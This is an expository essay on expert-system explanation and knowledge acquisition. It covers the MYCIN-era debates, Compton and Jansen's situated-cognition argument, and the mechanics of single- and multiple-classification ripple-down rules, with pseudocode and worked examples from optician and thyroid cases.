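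Clancey had earlier considered rewriting MYCIN's rules so that they followed an infection from its entry into the body to its symptoms, but many of those steps cannot be observed directly. He thought physicians mostly reach a diagnosis through simpler associations, then use the causal story to check that everything fits. A program that had to reason through the whole story might be easier to explain but worse at diagnosis. So he wrote a small program that added causal explanations to MYCIN's 40 rules for bacterial meningitis. For the alcoholism rule, for example, it added a step that MYCIN did not use in its own reasoning: alcoholics can inhale secretions from the mouth and throat, which carry bacteria into the lungs.

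A convincing explanation may mislead the user about what the program will do. Suppose a patient is presbyopic, long-sighted and astigmatic, and also has reduced tear production. The optician's program rejects contact lenses by rule 9, which depends on the first three facts. A separate explanation program has dry eyes on its list of reasons to avoid lenses, and gives that reason instead. The optician treats the patient's dry eyes and runs the program again, but it still recommends no lenses. The explanation was medically sound, but it did not identify the facts the program had used.

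The two stores of knowledge can also become inconsistent. Swartout pointed out that when programmers write explanations in advance as blocks of text, someone can change the program without changing the text, which then describes something the program no longer does. A reconstructive system is more flexible than stored text, but it has the same weakness if people maintain its two stores separately.

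Swartout thought inaccurate explanations could be useful in teaching. A later version of the digitalis adviser reduced the dose by an amount that depended on how low the potassium was. He suggested that a system could first describe the older, simpler method, a fixed reduction below a threshold, and then explain the difference, so that the user would eventually learn how the program worked. Reconstruction also seems reasonable for teaching, provided that the user can see the trace and knows which account is which. An expert looking for a faulty rule still needs the trace.

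### Which explanations users believed

In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (1995), Ye and Johnson compared three kinds of explanation in a laboratory experiment: traces of a system's reasoning steps, justifications for those steps and descriptions of its overall strategy. They asked twenty practising auditors to evaluate the output of a simulated auditing expert system, and measured how the explanations changed the auditors' belief in its conclusions. They found that explanations could make the advice more acceptable, and that justifications were the most effective.

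This supports Clancey and Swartout's view that users want more than a trace. But the sample was small and came from one profession, and a change in belief shows only that the auditors were persuaded. It doesn't show that they understood the system better or would have noticed a wrong conclusion. A convincing justification could even make such an error harder to catch.

### Whether separated knowledge is easier to change

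Clancey and Swartout also expected separating kinds of knowledge to help with maintenance. Clancey had seen how hard mixed rules were to change when he converted MYCIN's rules for NEOMYCIN, which took many hours of working out with the original authors what individual clauses were for. Adding rules had also made some concepts vague, such as "significance", which had come to cover both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination in a culture. The program could still give correct answers, but a new author would struggle to tell what the term meant.

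Bottaci (1985) examined the question through two case studies in *The Modifiability of Rule-Based Expert Systems*, a doctoral thesis at Brunel University. Each compared a rule-based system with a "second generation" successor that also represented knowledge in other ways. One compared MYCIN with NEOMYCIN, and the other compared PUFF, a program for diagnosing lung disease, with CENTAUR, which organised much of the same knowledge around descriptions of typical diseases.

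Bottaci considered three kinds of change to MYCIN and NEOMYCIN: adding screening knowledge (such as checking age before alcoholism), adding links between findings and diagnoses, and altering the strategy. For PUFF and CENTAUR, he looked at the context in which rules apply, the diagnostic strategy and the findings that first suggest a diagnosis. He asked whether each change was easy to make and, separately, whether the system represented the relevant knowledge clearly.

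He concluded that rules are inherently no easier or harder to modify than other representations. Either can be easy to change if the knowledge is suitably organised. In practice, an obscure representation can still make changes difficult, because the maintainer has to discover the organisation before she can preserve it. This partly supports Clancey. Separating strategy from medical facts, as Clancey did, should help because it makes the organisation visible, but that is not an argument against rules, and NEOMYCIN's own strategy consisted of rules.

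Bottaci based these conclusions on an analysis of the programs and did not time people maintaining them. The successors' designers also already knew what had gone wrong in the earlier systems, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the new design from the benefit of a second attempt.

Separating the knowledge also makes more work for the expert, who has to supply the rule, say what kind of knowledge it contains and place it in a classification. Clancey admitted that this could turn the expert into "a taxonomist of his or her own knowledge", which might take considerable help and patience.

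## Whether experts report their reasoning or justify their conclusions

Clancey and Swartout wanted experts to supply the reasons behind their rules. Compton and Jansen doubted that the reasons experts give describe how they think. They explained why in *A Philosophical Basis for Knowledge Acquisition*, a 1989 workshop paper that became a journal article in 1990.

Their doubt came from maintaining the thyroid system. Compton (2013), in *Situated cognition and knowledge acquisition research*, recalls that the system's knowledge base doubled in size over four years, while its accuracy rose from 96 to 99.7 per cent. During that time he could watch the experts at work. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, writes that they typically looked at a case, made a recommendation and, if prompted, named some features of the case to account for it.

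### The argument step by step

Compton and Jansen's argument has four steps:

1. When someone asks experts how they reached a conclusion, they do not report the process. They justify the conclusion.
2. They justify it by pointing to features that separate this case from the alternatives in view.
3. A justification therefore holds only in the context where the expert gave it.
4. A knowledge base should therefore store each justification with its context, and grow case by case.

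Suppose the optician fits hard lenses to a patient who is young, long-sighted and astigmatic and has normal tear production. A trainee asks why she didn't choose soft lenses, and she answers that the patient is astigmatic. A colleague asks why she fitted lenses at all, since last week she turned away an older patient whose other details were the same. She answers that the patient is young. Both answers are correct, but she chose each one to suit the question.

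The first answer is enough to choose between hard and soft lenses. In Cendrowska's table, all the patients who need hard lenses are astigmatic, and none of those who need soft ones are. But if a knowledge engineer turns the answer into the rule "if the patient is astigmatic, fit hard lenses", it will be wrong for eight of the twelve astigmatic patients, who should have no lenses. The optician wasn't thinking about those eight because the trainee had asked only about soft lenses.

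Compton and Jansen's remedy was to keep the context of each correction. The program should test for astigmatism only where it would otherwise have recommended soft lenses, and it should store the case that prompted the correction. Ripple-down rules do this by attaching the new rule as an exception to the rule that recommended soft lenses.

### Extraction and insight

The view they opposed treats expertise as a collection of statements that are true in any context. On this view, the expert already has the rules, and the knowledge engineer has to extract them. If the rules are incomplete, it must be because the expert was too busy or inarticulate, or because the engineer asked the wrong questions.

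Compton and Jansen connected this view with Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols. If an expert's thinking is made of symbols, an engineer might suppose that the expert's head contains a structure of concepts and rules to copy.

Compton and Jansen's alternative was the "insight hypothesis", which they took from the philosopher Bernard Lonergan. In Lonergan's account, a person faces puzzling data, suddenly grasps a possible explanation, puts it into words and then judges whether it is right. Scientists do this in search of general truths. Metanexus' *The Unrestricted Desire to Know* summarises Lonergan's view of common sense as a search for what is true here and now for a person or group. Compton and Jansen thought experts work in much the same way. An expert recognises what is wrong with a patient,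 then makes up a rule to support the judgement. The rule is a hypothesis, so the knowledge engineer should expect a later case to refute it.

This was one version of situated cognition, the view that people produce knowledge in particular situations instead of retrieving it from a store. Clancey had become a leading advocate, and according to Compton he even said that there is no knowledge in the mind. By 1993 Clancey had also reinterpreted his own work on MYCIN. He and his colleagues had thought an explanation showed why a rule was correct. He now called such explanations design rationales, which are written after the fact and help later readers see why someone wrote the rule and how to improve it.

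### The knowledge-modelling school

Other researchers also gave up on extraction, but because they saw a knowledge base as a model, they concluded that its builders should design it explicitly before filling it in. They included Clancey; the developers of KADS, a European method for building expert systems; and B. Chandrasekaran, who proposed a set of "generic tasks" that recur in many fields.

The usual design kept facts about the subject apart from problem-solving methods, which are general procedures for tasks such as diagnosis or scheduling. Builders could then reuse a method from a library in a new field. To build the lens program, a team might decide that choosing lenses is a classification problem and pick a standard method for it. They would then define the kinds of fact the method needs, and only after that ask the optician for rules. Compton and Jansen would have given her a program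 that recommended no lenses for anyone and let her correct it.

Richards proposes capturing what experts do with cases first and looking for the underlying models afterwards. Richards defends this order with a distinction from Shaw and Woodward (1989) between three models of a problem. The first is the mental model an expert may have, the second is the expert's description of it, and the third is the model the knowledge engineer builds from that description. Each step can introduce errors, and even the mental model may not match how the expert solves the problem.

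Clancey saw no contradiction in belonging to both groups. Menzies (1996), in *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition*, reports that Clancey warned against confusing practical advice on knowledge acquisition with theories of human intelligence. Menzies disagreed, arguing that if knowledge changes whenever people use it, builders can't expect to save much work by reusing old models and should put more effort into changing them. In practice, they disagree about how much of a good model anyone can know before seeing cases.

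### What experts can say about their own thinking

The evidence for the first step is suggestive. Klein (2011) argues in *Insight* that people cannot explicitly trace the origins of their intuitive judgements, because these come from tacit knowledge built up through experience. Menzies repeats a story from Luc Steels about an expert who could not solve a problem over the telephone but solved it as soon as he walked into the room. The expert may have relied on sights or sounds that he could not have asked about, or the caller may have left something out.

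Mildred Shaw ran a more systematic study, which Menzies also describes. Geologists built knowledge bases on the same subject, reviewed each other's, and reviewed their own again after twelve weeks. One expert understood about three-fifths of her own earlier work. She understood 31.2 per cent of a colleague's and agreed with 8.3 per cent of it. These figures are evidence against the idea that experts share a fixed set of rules. They don't show whether the experts had originally described their reasoning accurately, since people can give a correct account and later forget what they meant.

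A direct test would compare the reasons an expert gives with what produced the judgement, and none of this evidence does that. The claim that experts *never* report their reasoning is probably too strong. A physician who multiplies a dose of digitalis by 0.8 because the patient's calcium is high can presumably say so. The claim is more plausible for judgements that experts make at a glance.

However, the rest of the argument needs only the weaker premise that experts leave out conditions they take for granted. The optician's answer about astigmatism would make the same bad rule even if it described her thinking exactly, because she had already assumed that the patient could wear lenses.

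### General knowledge

The third step is also too strong. A justification may hold well beyond the context where the expert gave it. If the optician turns away one patient because of reduced tear production, the same reason applies to all twelve patients in the table with reduced tears. This reason sounds no more general than her remark about astigmatism, and she may not find out which of the two generalises until she meets other patients. That is a good reason to store the context, but it doesn't show that all knowledge is local. Researchers who use ripple-down rules have themselves looked for general concepts. *Design ontology in context*, for example, combines such rules with formal concept analysis, a mathematical method that groups things by shared attributes.

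Menzies accepted a weak version of situated cognition, the view that using knowledge changes it, so no written description is final. He rejected the strong version, the view that symbolic descriptions are the wrong basis for intelligent programs. Simon and Alonso Vera had objected that situated cognition made no clear predictions and that symbolic programs already reproduced much of what experts do. Menzies thought these objections applied only to the strong version. He added that Vera and Simon were judging finished programs and ignoring the effort of building them.

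His main evidence for the weak version was the thyroid system. It interpreted results from laboratory equipment that did not change, yet after years of maintenance it still kept needing major corrections. Menzies said that steady growth in the knowledge base would support the weak version, while growth that levelled off would count against it. The data fitted either curve, and the hospital retired the system before anyone could tell which was right. Even steady growth would not have settled the question, since a fixed subject with many rare diseases could also keep producing new rules for years.

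The same problem affects his evidence from machine learning. Jason Catlett had trained decision trees for eleven problems, first on all the cases and then on a random half of them. Using all the cases reduced the error by an average of 0.97 per cent and made the trees 53 per cent larger. The extra cases changed the trees, but a decision-tree program has no social context and does not justify its conclusions to anyone.

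The evidence on reusing models is mixed. In a study by Corbridge and colleagues, people extracted medical knowledge from transcripts of a doctor interviewing a patient. Those guided by a mature KADS model of diagnosis did not perform significantly differently from those given a deliberately vague one. Marques and colleagues, however, reported that nine applications took between 1 and 17 days to build with a toolkit of reusable methods, compared with 63 to 250 days without it. Menzies criticised the second study because the products were not properly comparable. When a reviewer complained that Menzies's own evidence was unconvincing, he agreed, but said it was enough to justify more experiments.

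### Whether the method needs the philosophy

Ripple-down rules could work even if Compton and Jansen were wrong about how experts think. The method needs an expert who can recognise a wrong conclusion and name a feature that separates the current case from an earlier one. That feature need not have played any part in the expert's own decision. Compton later recast the philosophy as a claim about what people can do, which is to tell concrete situations apart and give reasons for treating them differently.

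In *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, Kang, Preston and Compton tested the method with a program in place of the human expert. The program reports its reasoning, because it takes its reasons from the rules it used to classify the case, and the method can still build a knowledge base from its answers. This suggests, though the paper wasn't written to show it, that the method doesn't depend on experts justifying their conclusions rather than reporting their reasoning.

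An expert system does not always need to think like an expert. In *Cognitive Emulation in Expert System Design*, Slatter reviewed the arguments for imitating human thinking and concluded that some imitation is inherent in designing these systems, but that unselective imitation is unrealistic and undesirable.

For the same reason, the method's success can't prove the philosophy. Richards calls ripple-down rules a counterexample to the view that builders need complex descriptive models before they start. Working systems are enough to establish that claim, but not to show that a team that started with a model would have done worse.

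### The experiment Menzies proposed

Menzies wanted to compare analysis-first and maintenance-first development by building the same application both ways. In the analysis-first version, skilled developers would enter most of the knowledge before the program processed any cases, as in KADS. In the maintenance-first version, they would add most of it while correcting errors, as with ripple-down rules. Researchers would repeat the comparison on several similar applications.

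To compare the results, he planned to translate both knowledge bases into graphs of causes and effects and score them with HT4, a program that measures how much of a system's known behaviour a model can explain. In his small example, *a* and *b* have both risen, and the model has to explain why *d* and *e* have risen and *f* has fallen. According to the model, the rise in *a* should push *c* up and the rise in *b* should push it down. Nobody has measured *c*, so HT4 tries the two possibilities separately. The model explains all three effects if *c* rose, but only two if it fell. HT4 takes the better result, so the model scores 100 per cent.

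Real models can do much worse. Menzies applied HT4 to a published model of how the body regulates glucose and found that the model could explain only 55 per cent of the observations. An earlier version of the program had given a figure of 69 per cent. That earlier test exposed errors that the model's author, George Smythe, had not known about and found exciting.

In the proposed experiment, HT4 would also pick out the "good" links in each graph, those that helped to explain observations. The method that produced more good links sooner would be the better one. Menzies would track how often developers changed those links once the system was in use. If the changes soon dwindled, situated cognition would be irrelevant to building expert systems in practice.

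He went further and said that a win for analysis-first building would falsify the premise that knowledge depends on context. That doesn't follow, because the analysts might win through better tools or an unusually tidy subject, even if their experts were making up every reason on the spot. The experiment could have shown which method to use but would have provided little evidence about how experts think.

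No one appears to have run an experiment comparing a team of analysts with a team of maintainers. In *Evaluation of Incremental Knowledge Acquisition with Simulated Experts*, Compton and Cao say that methods of this kind are difficult to evaluate because experts' time is expensive. The closest study is probably a simulation by Cao and Compton, in *Knowledge Acquisition Evaluation Using Simulated Experts*. It examined how much it matters to acquire the structure of a subject's concepts and to keep stored cases, but did not compare the two kinds of team.

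Compton recalls intense discussion of situated cognition at the knowledge acquisition workshops of the late 1980s and early 1990s. The discussion faded as researchers turned to problem-solving methods and then to ontologies (formal descriptions of the concepts in a field). In *Situated cognition in the semantic web era*, Compton, Kang and colleagues concluded that after twenty years, the challenge from situated cognition had had little effect on how people built AI systems.

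## Ripple-down rules: correcting a conclusion by adding an exception

Ripple-down rules form a tree, so each correction applies only in the context where it was made. In the original version, single-classification ripple-down rules, the program gives each case exactly one conclusion. An expert who disagrees with that conclusion adds a new rule where the program's search ended and leaves the existing rules unchanged.

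### How the tree reaches a conclusion

Each node of the tree holds one rule, with a premise and a conclusion, and has up to two outgoing links. If the premise is true of the case, the program follows the if-true link; otherwise it follows the if-false link. The search starts at the root, which holds the default and has a premise that is always true, and ends when the program needs a link that isn't there. The program then gives the conclusion of the last rule it found true, which is the rule that *decides* the case.

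Suppose the optician started with a program that recommended no lenses for anyone, and has corrected it four times. Her tree might look like this:

- Rule 0 (always true): fit no lenses.
  - *If true*, rule 1: if tear production is normal, fit soft lenses.
    - *If true*, rule 2: if the patient is astigmatic, fit hard lenses.
      - *If true*, rule 4: if the patient is long-sighted, fit no lenses.
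      - *If false*, rule 3: if the patient is presbyopic and short-sighted, fit no lenses.

For a presbyopic, long-sighted patient with normal tear production and no astigmatism, rules 0 and 1 are true. Rule 2 is false, so the program goes on to rule 3, which is also false because the patient is long-sighted. Rule 3 has no if-false link, so the search ends. The last true rule was rule 1, so the patient correctly gets soft lenses.

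Rules 2 and 3 are both exceptions to rule 1. An if-true link leads from a rule to an exception to that rule, while an if-false link leads to another exception at the same level. On its own, rule 4 would deny lenses to every long-sighted patient, but here it applies only to those with normal tear production and astigmatism. A program can explain its conclusion by listing the conditions along the path, as Richards describes. Rule 3, for example, becomes "if tear production is normal and the patient is not astigmatic, but is presbyopic and short-sighted, fit no lenses".

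The inference procedure fits in a few lines:

```
infer(case):
    rule = root
    while rule exists:
        last = rule
        if rule.premise is true of case:
            decider = rule
            rule = rule.if_true
        else:
            rule = rule.if_false
    return decider, last
```

It returns the rule that decided the case and the last rule tested. These may be the same rule, but in the example above, rule 1 decided the case and rule 3 was tested last.

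Ripple-down rules form a kind of decision tree, but Gaines and Compton point out that, unlike in the usual kind, a premise can combine several conditions and a case can get its conclusion from a rule in the middle of the tree instead of at a leaf. They add that ripple-down rules can express exactly what production rules can; the two differ in what happens when someone adds a rule.

### Where a new rule goes

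When the expert rejects a conclusion, the program uses the same two rules to place her correction:

```
correct(case, right_conclusion):
    decider, last = infer(case)
    old_case = decider.cornerstone
    expert chooses a premise that is true of case
        and false of old_case
    new = rule(premise, right_conclusion, cornerstone = case)
    if last is decider:
        last.if_true = new
    else:
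        last.if_false = new
```

The program stores each added rule with its cornerstone, the case that prompted the expert to add it. The default usually has no cornerstone, so an expert correcting it can choose any features of the new case for the new rule. The link that receives the new rule is always empty, because the search ended there.

*A Robust Transformation-Based Learning Approach* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that labels each word with its part of speech. To label "anticipate" in the phrase "as investors anticipate a recovery", the program tests six rules. The third rule's condition is true because the word before "anticipate" is a plural noun, so the rule labels "anticipate" as a present-tense verb. The last three rules are exceptions to the third, and their conditions are all false, so the label stands. If the label had been wrong, the correction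 would have been a fourth exception to the third rule, attached to the sixth rule's if-false link.

The default can also come from another program. Nguyen and colleagues first run a simple tagger that mostly gives each word its most common label, and they keep that label if no other rule applies. *Paul Compton's home page* describes the same arrangement in a system for detecting duplicate invoices, where the original program's answer stands unless a ripple-down rule replaces it. An expert can sometimes demonstrate a correction instead of writing it as a rule. In Brameld, Castro and colleagues' *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (2024), a human trainer supervises a program that sends emergency services around a simulated city. If she disagrees with a decision, she takes over and demonstrates the right one, and the program builds a new rule from the demonstration.

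### Two corrections to the thyroid system

Gaines and Compton show how an expert chooses a premise, using part of Compton's reconstruction of the Garvan thyroid system. The system has 61 possible conclusions, numbered 00 to 60, some of them combinations of diagnoses. In a rule's name, the number before the point identifies its cornerstone case and the number after it gives the diagnosis. TSH is the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, and T3, TT4, T4U and FTI are measurements related to the hormones the thyroid produces. The top of the tree contains these six rules:

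- Rule 0.00 (always true): diagnosis 00, no thyroid disorder.
  - *If true*, rule 1.46: if T3 is high, TSH is high, FTI is normal and "antithyroid" is true, diagnosis 46.
    - *If true*, rule 497.48: if TT4 is normal and T4U is borderline high, diagnosis 48.
    - *If false*, rule 2.32: if T3 is low and FTI is low, diagnosis 32.
      - *If true*, rule 25.11: if TSH is high, diagnosis 11.
      - *If false*, rule 3.01: if T3 is high, FTI is high and "hyperthyroid" is true, diagnosis 01.

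Case 41 is a woman with low T3, low FTI and high TSH. Rule 0.00 is true, rule 1.46 is false, and rules 2.32 and 25.11 are true, so the program gives diagnosis 11. The expert says it should be 15. Since rule 25.11 was the last rule tested and was true, the correction goes on its if-true link.

The program then shows her how the new patient differs from case 25, the cornerstone of rule 25.11:

| Attribute | Case 25 | Case 41 |
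|---|---|---|
| sick | false | true |
| ovulatory | true | false |
| borderline TSH | missing | high |
| no comment | true | false |

Gaines and Compton leave the last row out of their written list but include it in their table of cases. Any one or more of the four differences would separate the patients, which gives 15 possible premises. Adding conditions makes the rule narrower. The expert chose "sick" alone, creating rule 41.15, which gives diagnosis 15 if the patient is sick.

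As a free-standing production rule, rule 41.15 would wrongly give diagnosis 15 to cases 2 and 79, which are also sick. But the program tests it only after finding low T3, low FTI and high TSH. Case 2 has a normal TSH, so it fails rule 25.11 and never reaches rule 41.15.

The program cannot check whether the expert has chosen a sensible condition. Requiring "no comment" to be false would also have separated the two patients, even though that attribute apparently records only whether the referring doctor had written anything. The list shows which conditions distinguish these two cases, but the expert has to know which ones matter medically.

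For case 79, rule 2.32 is true but rule 25.11 is false, because the patient has no TSH result. Rule 2.32 therefore gives the conclusion, diagnosis 32. The correct diagnosis is 14 according to the paper's table and diagram, though a sentence in the text has 01. This time the last rule tested was false, so the correction goes on the if-false link of rule 25.11, where it becomes a second exception to rule 2.32.

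The comparison is now with case 2, the cornerstone of rule 2.32. "Hypothyroid" and "ovulatory" are true for case 79 and false for case 2, and the reverse holds for "no comment". The cases also differ in TSH and in the borderline readings for T3 and FTI. The expert wrote rule 79.14, which gives diagnosis 14 if TSH is missing, "hypothyroid" is true and the patient is sick. Either of the first two conditions is enough to separate the cases. "Sick" is true of both, so it only narrows the rule, as "short-sighted" does in the optician's rule 3.

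Sometimes no premise can separate the new case from the old one because their recorded features are the same. Gaines and Compton suggest that the expert look for missing data, accept that the features leave the diagnosis open, or add an attribute that distinguishes the patients. Only a person can add such an attribute, because a program that learns from a fixed table has no others to draw on.

Suppose the expert instead edits rule 25.11, as she would in an ordinary production system, by adding "and the patient is not sick" to its premise. Case 41 now fails the rule and goes back to rule 2.32, which gives it diagnosis 32, also wrong. Every other sick patient whom rule 25.11 had been diagnosing also gets diagnosis 32, including any for whom 11 was right. To edit a rule safely, she would have to consider the cases under its parent as well as its own.

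### Why a correction affects only one rule's cases

Gaines and Compton state that a new rule can change the conclusion only for cases that the rule it corrects was deciding.

1. There is only one route from the root to R, because the structure is a tree. Every case that R decides takes this route and gets the same results at each rule along it.
2. After R, the program follows R's if-true link, if there is one. Every later rule it tests must be false, or that rule would decide the case instead. So the program can follow only if-false links until it reaches one that is empty.
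3. Every case that R decides therefore ends at the same empty link. No other case ends there, because the route to that link fixes which rule was the last true one.
4. The correction goes on that link, so the program tests the new rule on exactly the cases that R was deciding. If the new premise is false, R still decides the case. If it is true, the new rule decides it.

With ripple-down rules, the optician's tenth rule from the earlier example, "if the patient is presbyopic, fit no lenses", would have been attached as an exception to the rule for hard lenses, so it could not have affected the long-sighted patients without astigmatism who were correctly getting soft lenses.

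The proof also shows why the expert needs to compare the new case with only one stored case. A new rule decides its own cornerstone case. Only an exception to that rule could later change the result, and the procedure requires every such exception to be false of the cornerstone. So each rule continues to decide its own cornerstone case and no other rule's. In their 1990 article, which Richards quotes, Compton and Jansen described checking all the cornerstone cases after every change, which is unnecessary with this tree.

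### What can still go wrong

The proof limits which cases can change, but some of them may change from right to wrong. The optician's rule 4 is an example. Before she added it, rule 2 recommended hard lenses for all six kinds of patient in Cendrowska's table who have astigmatism and normal tear production. This was right for four of them. Suppose the cornerstone of rule 2 was young and short-sighted, and the patient who prompted the correction was presbyopic and long-sighted. She could have used either difference or both:

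| Premise of the new rule | Become right | Become wrong | Stay wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| long-sighted | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| presbyopic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| presbyopic and long-sighted | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Any of the three premises would correct the conclusion for the current patient without changing it for the cornerstone case. She chose "long-sighted", so the program now wrongly recommends no lenses for young, long-sighted patients with astigmatism, for whom it had been recommending the right ones. She may not discover this error until she sees such a patient. She can then add "if the patient is young, fit hard lenses" as an exception to rule 4, which makes the program correct for all 24 patients.

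The same thing can happen to a case the program has already processed correctly, because it stores only the cases that prompted a rule. Kang and colleagues measured this with their simulated experts by retesting each knowledge base, as it grew, on every case it had already processed. They found some errors, though the error rate was always well below that for new cases. Checking each new rule against all earlier cases would catch such errors, and UNSW's teaching slides, *Ripple Down Rules*, list this as an option. But it would give the expert more to check and still couldn't prevent errors on new cases.

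The limit also gives less protection when the expert corrects a rule that decides many cases. The default may decide most of them. In the thyroid data that Kang and colleagues used, the null conclusion was right for 77.3 per cent of cases. An expert who corrects the default with a careless premise could change the result for a large part of the laboratory's work.

Containment also has a drawback, because a correction made in one part of the tree has no effect elsewhere. Suppose the optician decides that nobody with an eye infection should have contact lenses. In her five-rule tree she needs one exception under rule 1, for patients who would get soft lenses, and another under rule 2, for those who would get hard ones. *Ripple down rules*, a 1992 paper from Compton's group, acknowledges that experts may have to re-enter some knowledge. The other limitation it mentions is that the program has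 to treat a patient's several diseases as one composite disease.

### Several conclusions for one case

Multiple-classification ripple-down rules remove the need for composites. A rule can have any number of exceptions, and there are no if-false links. The program tests all the exceptions to a rule that is true, then all the exceptions to each of those that are true, and so on. Each path that it follows ends at a last true rule, and the program gives the conclusions of all these rules. Dazeley and Kang, in *Generalising Symbolic Knowledge in Online Classification and Prediction*, set out the procedure recursively, in essentially this form:

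```
classify(rule, case):
    answers = empty list
    for each exception to rule:
        if exception.premise is true of case:
            add classify(exception, case) to answers
    if no exception was true:
        add rule.conclusion to answers
    return answers
```

The program calls this on the root, so the default still applies when nothing else does.

Richards compares the two versions on five animals:

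| Animal | Recorded features |
|---|---|
| frog | croaks; reproduces in water |
| leopard | growls; black spots; suckles its young |
| toad | croaks; black spots; short back legs; reproduces in water |
| tiger | growls; stripes; suckles its young |
| panther | black spots; black colour; suckles its young |

In the single-classification version, the expert writes the rule "if it croaks, frog" for the frog. The leopard doesn't croak, so its rule, "if it has black spots, leopard", goes on the frog rule's if-false link. The toad also croaks, so the program calls it a frog without testing the leopard rule. The expert then adds an exception to the frog rule, using a feature the toad has and the frog lacks, such as short back legs.

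In the multiple-classification version, the expert can also record each animal's type. She adds a second rule for the frog, "if it reproduces in water, amphibian", and one for the leopard, "if it suckles its young, mammal". All four rules are direct exceptions to the default, so the program tests each on the toad. It concludes that the toad is a frog, a leopard and an amphibian. The expert keeps "amphibian" and corrects the other two conclusions with an exception under each. The tiger then needs only one new rule, since the program already classifies it as a mammal. The panther also needs only one, an exception to the leopard rule.

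If a conclusion is wrong and needs no replacement, the expert can add a stopping rule, which is an exception with an empty conclusion. For example, she could attach a stopping rule for short back legs to the leopard rule to prevent the program from calling the toad a leopard. A stopping rule with no condition cancels the rule above it altogether.

The expert may have to correct the same mistake more than once, because several paths can lead to it. In a variation on the example, Richards adds a second frog, which has no recorded croak but eats flies, so the program needs a second frog rule. A toad that croaks and eats flies then satisfies both rules, and each needs an exception. Richards reports that in commercial versions, the expert writes the first correction and the program attaches it to every other rule that would make the same mistake.

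### More stored cases to check

In the multiple-classification version, a match on one rule no longer stops the program from testing the next. Suppose the expert identifies the tiger by its growl. The single-classification tree still classifies the leopard correctly, because the leopard rule comes first and the leopard never reaches the tiger rule. In the multiple-classification tree, the program tests both rules on every animal, and because the leopard growls too, the program would classify it as both a leopard and a tiger. The expert has to use the tiger's stripes instead.

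A new rule can therefore affect any case that satisfies its parent, even if another exception already gives that case the right conclusion. A direct exception to the default can affect every case. The expert has to distinguish the new case from all the cornerstone cases that could reach the new rule, except those that should have the same conclusion. Fewer cornerstone cases can reach rules deeper in the tree.

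There may be no single feature that separates the new case from all of them. Suppose a new patient is young and astigmatic, one stored patient is young but not astigmatic, and another is astigmatic but presbyopic. Neither youth nor astigmatism is enough, but the two together are. Kang and colleagues handle this by comparing one case at a time:

1. The program lists the stored cases that could reach the new rule and should not have its conclusion.
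2. It shows the expert the differences between the new case and one case on the list.
3. She chooses one or more of the differences, which become conditions of the rule.
4. The program removes every stored case that fails the conditions chosen so far.
5. If any cases remain, it shows her another, and she adds further conditions.

One choice can eliminate many cases, so the expert usually sees only a few. Kang and colleagues tested this in a deliberately unfavourable setup, adding every new conclusion directly under the default, where the most stored cases could reach it. Their experts saw an average of two to four comparisons on chess data, two to six on thyroid data and three to five on tic-tac-toe, excluding a simulated expert that chose conditions at random. Even the random expert never needed more than 19. Each case in these data sets had one right conclusion, so the figures don't show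 how much checking a system with many independent conclusions would need.

To correct a wrong conclusion, the program can add the new one under it as an exception, or directly under the default with a stopping rule to remove the wrong one. Kang and colleagues consider both workable. Adding an exception usually means fewer stored cases to check, but the new rule then applies only where its parent does. Placing the rule under the default makes it available to every case, so the expert doesn't have to enter it again elsewhere.

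Compton and Cao say that cornerstone cases guard the program's past performance and help the expert think of conditions. To test how much they matter, they simulated 100,000 cases using a simplified version of ripple-down rules with only two levels below the default, one for conclusions and one for rules that delete them. A "good" expert's rule had a 0.2 probability of covering a case it shouldn't, and the same probability of missing one it should cover. For an "average" expert, both probabilities were 0.3. Checking cornerstone cases made little difference for the good expert but clearly reduced how often the average expert had to correct the system. The simulated mistakes were random, whereas a real expert may make the same mistake repeatedly, so the result is better evidence that checking helps than of how much it helps.

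Many later systems still check cornerstone cases but no longer show the expert a list of differences. Richards explains that the lists became too long to review. The expert can instead choose conditions directly from the new case, and the program can test them against the stored cases.

### When several conclusions take fewer rules

For the five animals, the multiple-classification version needs eight rules besides the default to give both the animal and its type. The single-classification version needs five rules to name the animals. If the expert later wants the types too, she has to override each of the five with a composite conclusion such as "frog and amphibian", which brings the total to ten.

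If the expert uses composite conclusions from the start, however, the single-classification version needs only five rules, while the multiple-classification version needs six because the toad still triggers the leopard rule and requires an extra exception. Richards notes that this difference depends on the order of the cases and the expert's choices. Five rules would have been enough for either version if the expert had seen the toad before the leopard, or had made growling a condition of the leopard rule along with black spots.

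The multiple-classification version has a much larger advantage when the conclusions are independent. Suppose a laboratory report needs one of ten comments on each of three unrelated tests. If one rule is enough for each comment, the multiple-classification version needs 30 rules. The single-classification version may need a separate conclusion for each of the 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations. In practice, many combinations may never occur, and an expert writes rules only for those she meets.

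Compton says that single classification limited PEIRS, the first ripple-down system in clinical use, which interpreted pathology reports at a Sydney hospital. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to Compton and Kang's book on the method, records that Pacific Knowledge Systems, a company that came after PEIRS, adopted the multiple-classification version so that a report could carry several independent conclusions. The single-classification version remains in use in YAWL, an open-source workflow language in which each decision point can have its own tree.

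## Whether ripple-down rules stay easy to maintain

The containment proof shows which conclusions a correction can change, but not how long an expert takes to write a correction or how many more the system will need. A knowledge base stays easy to maintain if adding a correction to thousands of rules takes about as little time, and breaks about as few correct conclusions, as adding one to ten rules. The number of corrections also matters, because even corrections that take a minute each are a burden if the system needs a hundred a day.

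Nearly all the evidence comes from people who developed ripple-down rules or sold software based on them.

### From the thyroid system to PEIRS

Garvan ES-1, the thyroid program Compton had maintained, went into routine use in 1984 and produced about 6,000 interpretations a year. Gaines and Compton report that it grew to about 650 rules covering sixty diagnoses. Compton's reconstruction with ripple-down rules had about 550 simpler rules, and the rate of adding rules rose from about two a day to ten an hour.

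Over an eight-hour day, that is a fortyfold increase. Some of the increase probably came from hindsight, since the reconstruction had thousands of old cases on file and covered diagnoses that people had already spent years working out. The two-a-day figure presumably includes time spent looking for side effects, which the method is meant to eliminate, but Gaines and Compton give no breakdown.

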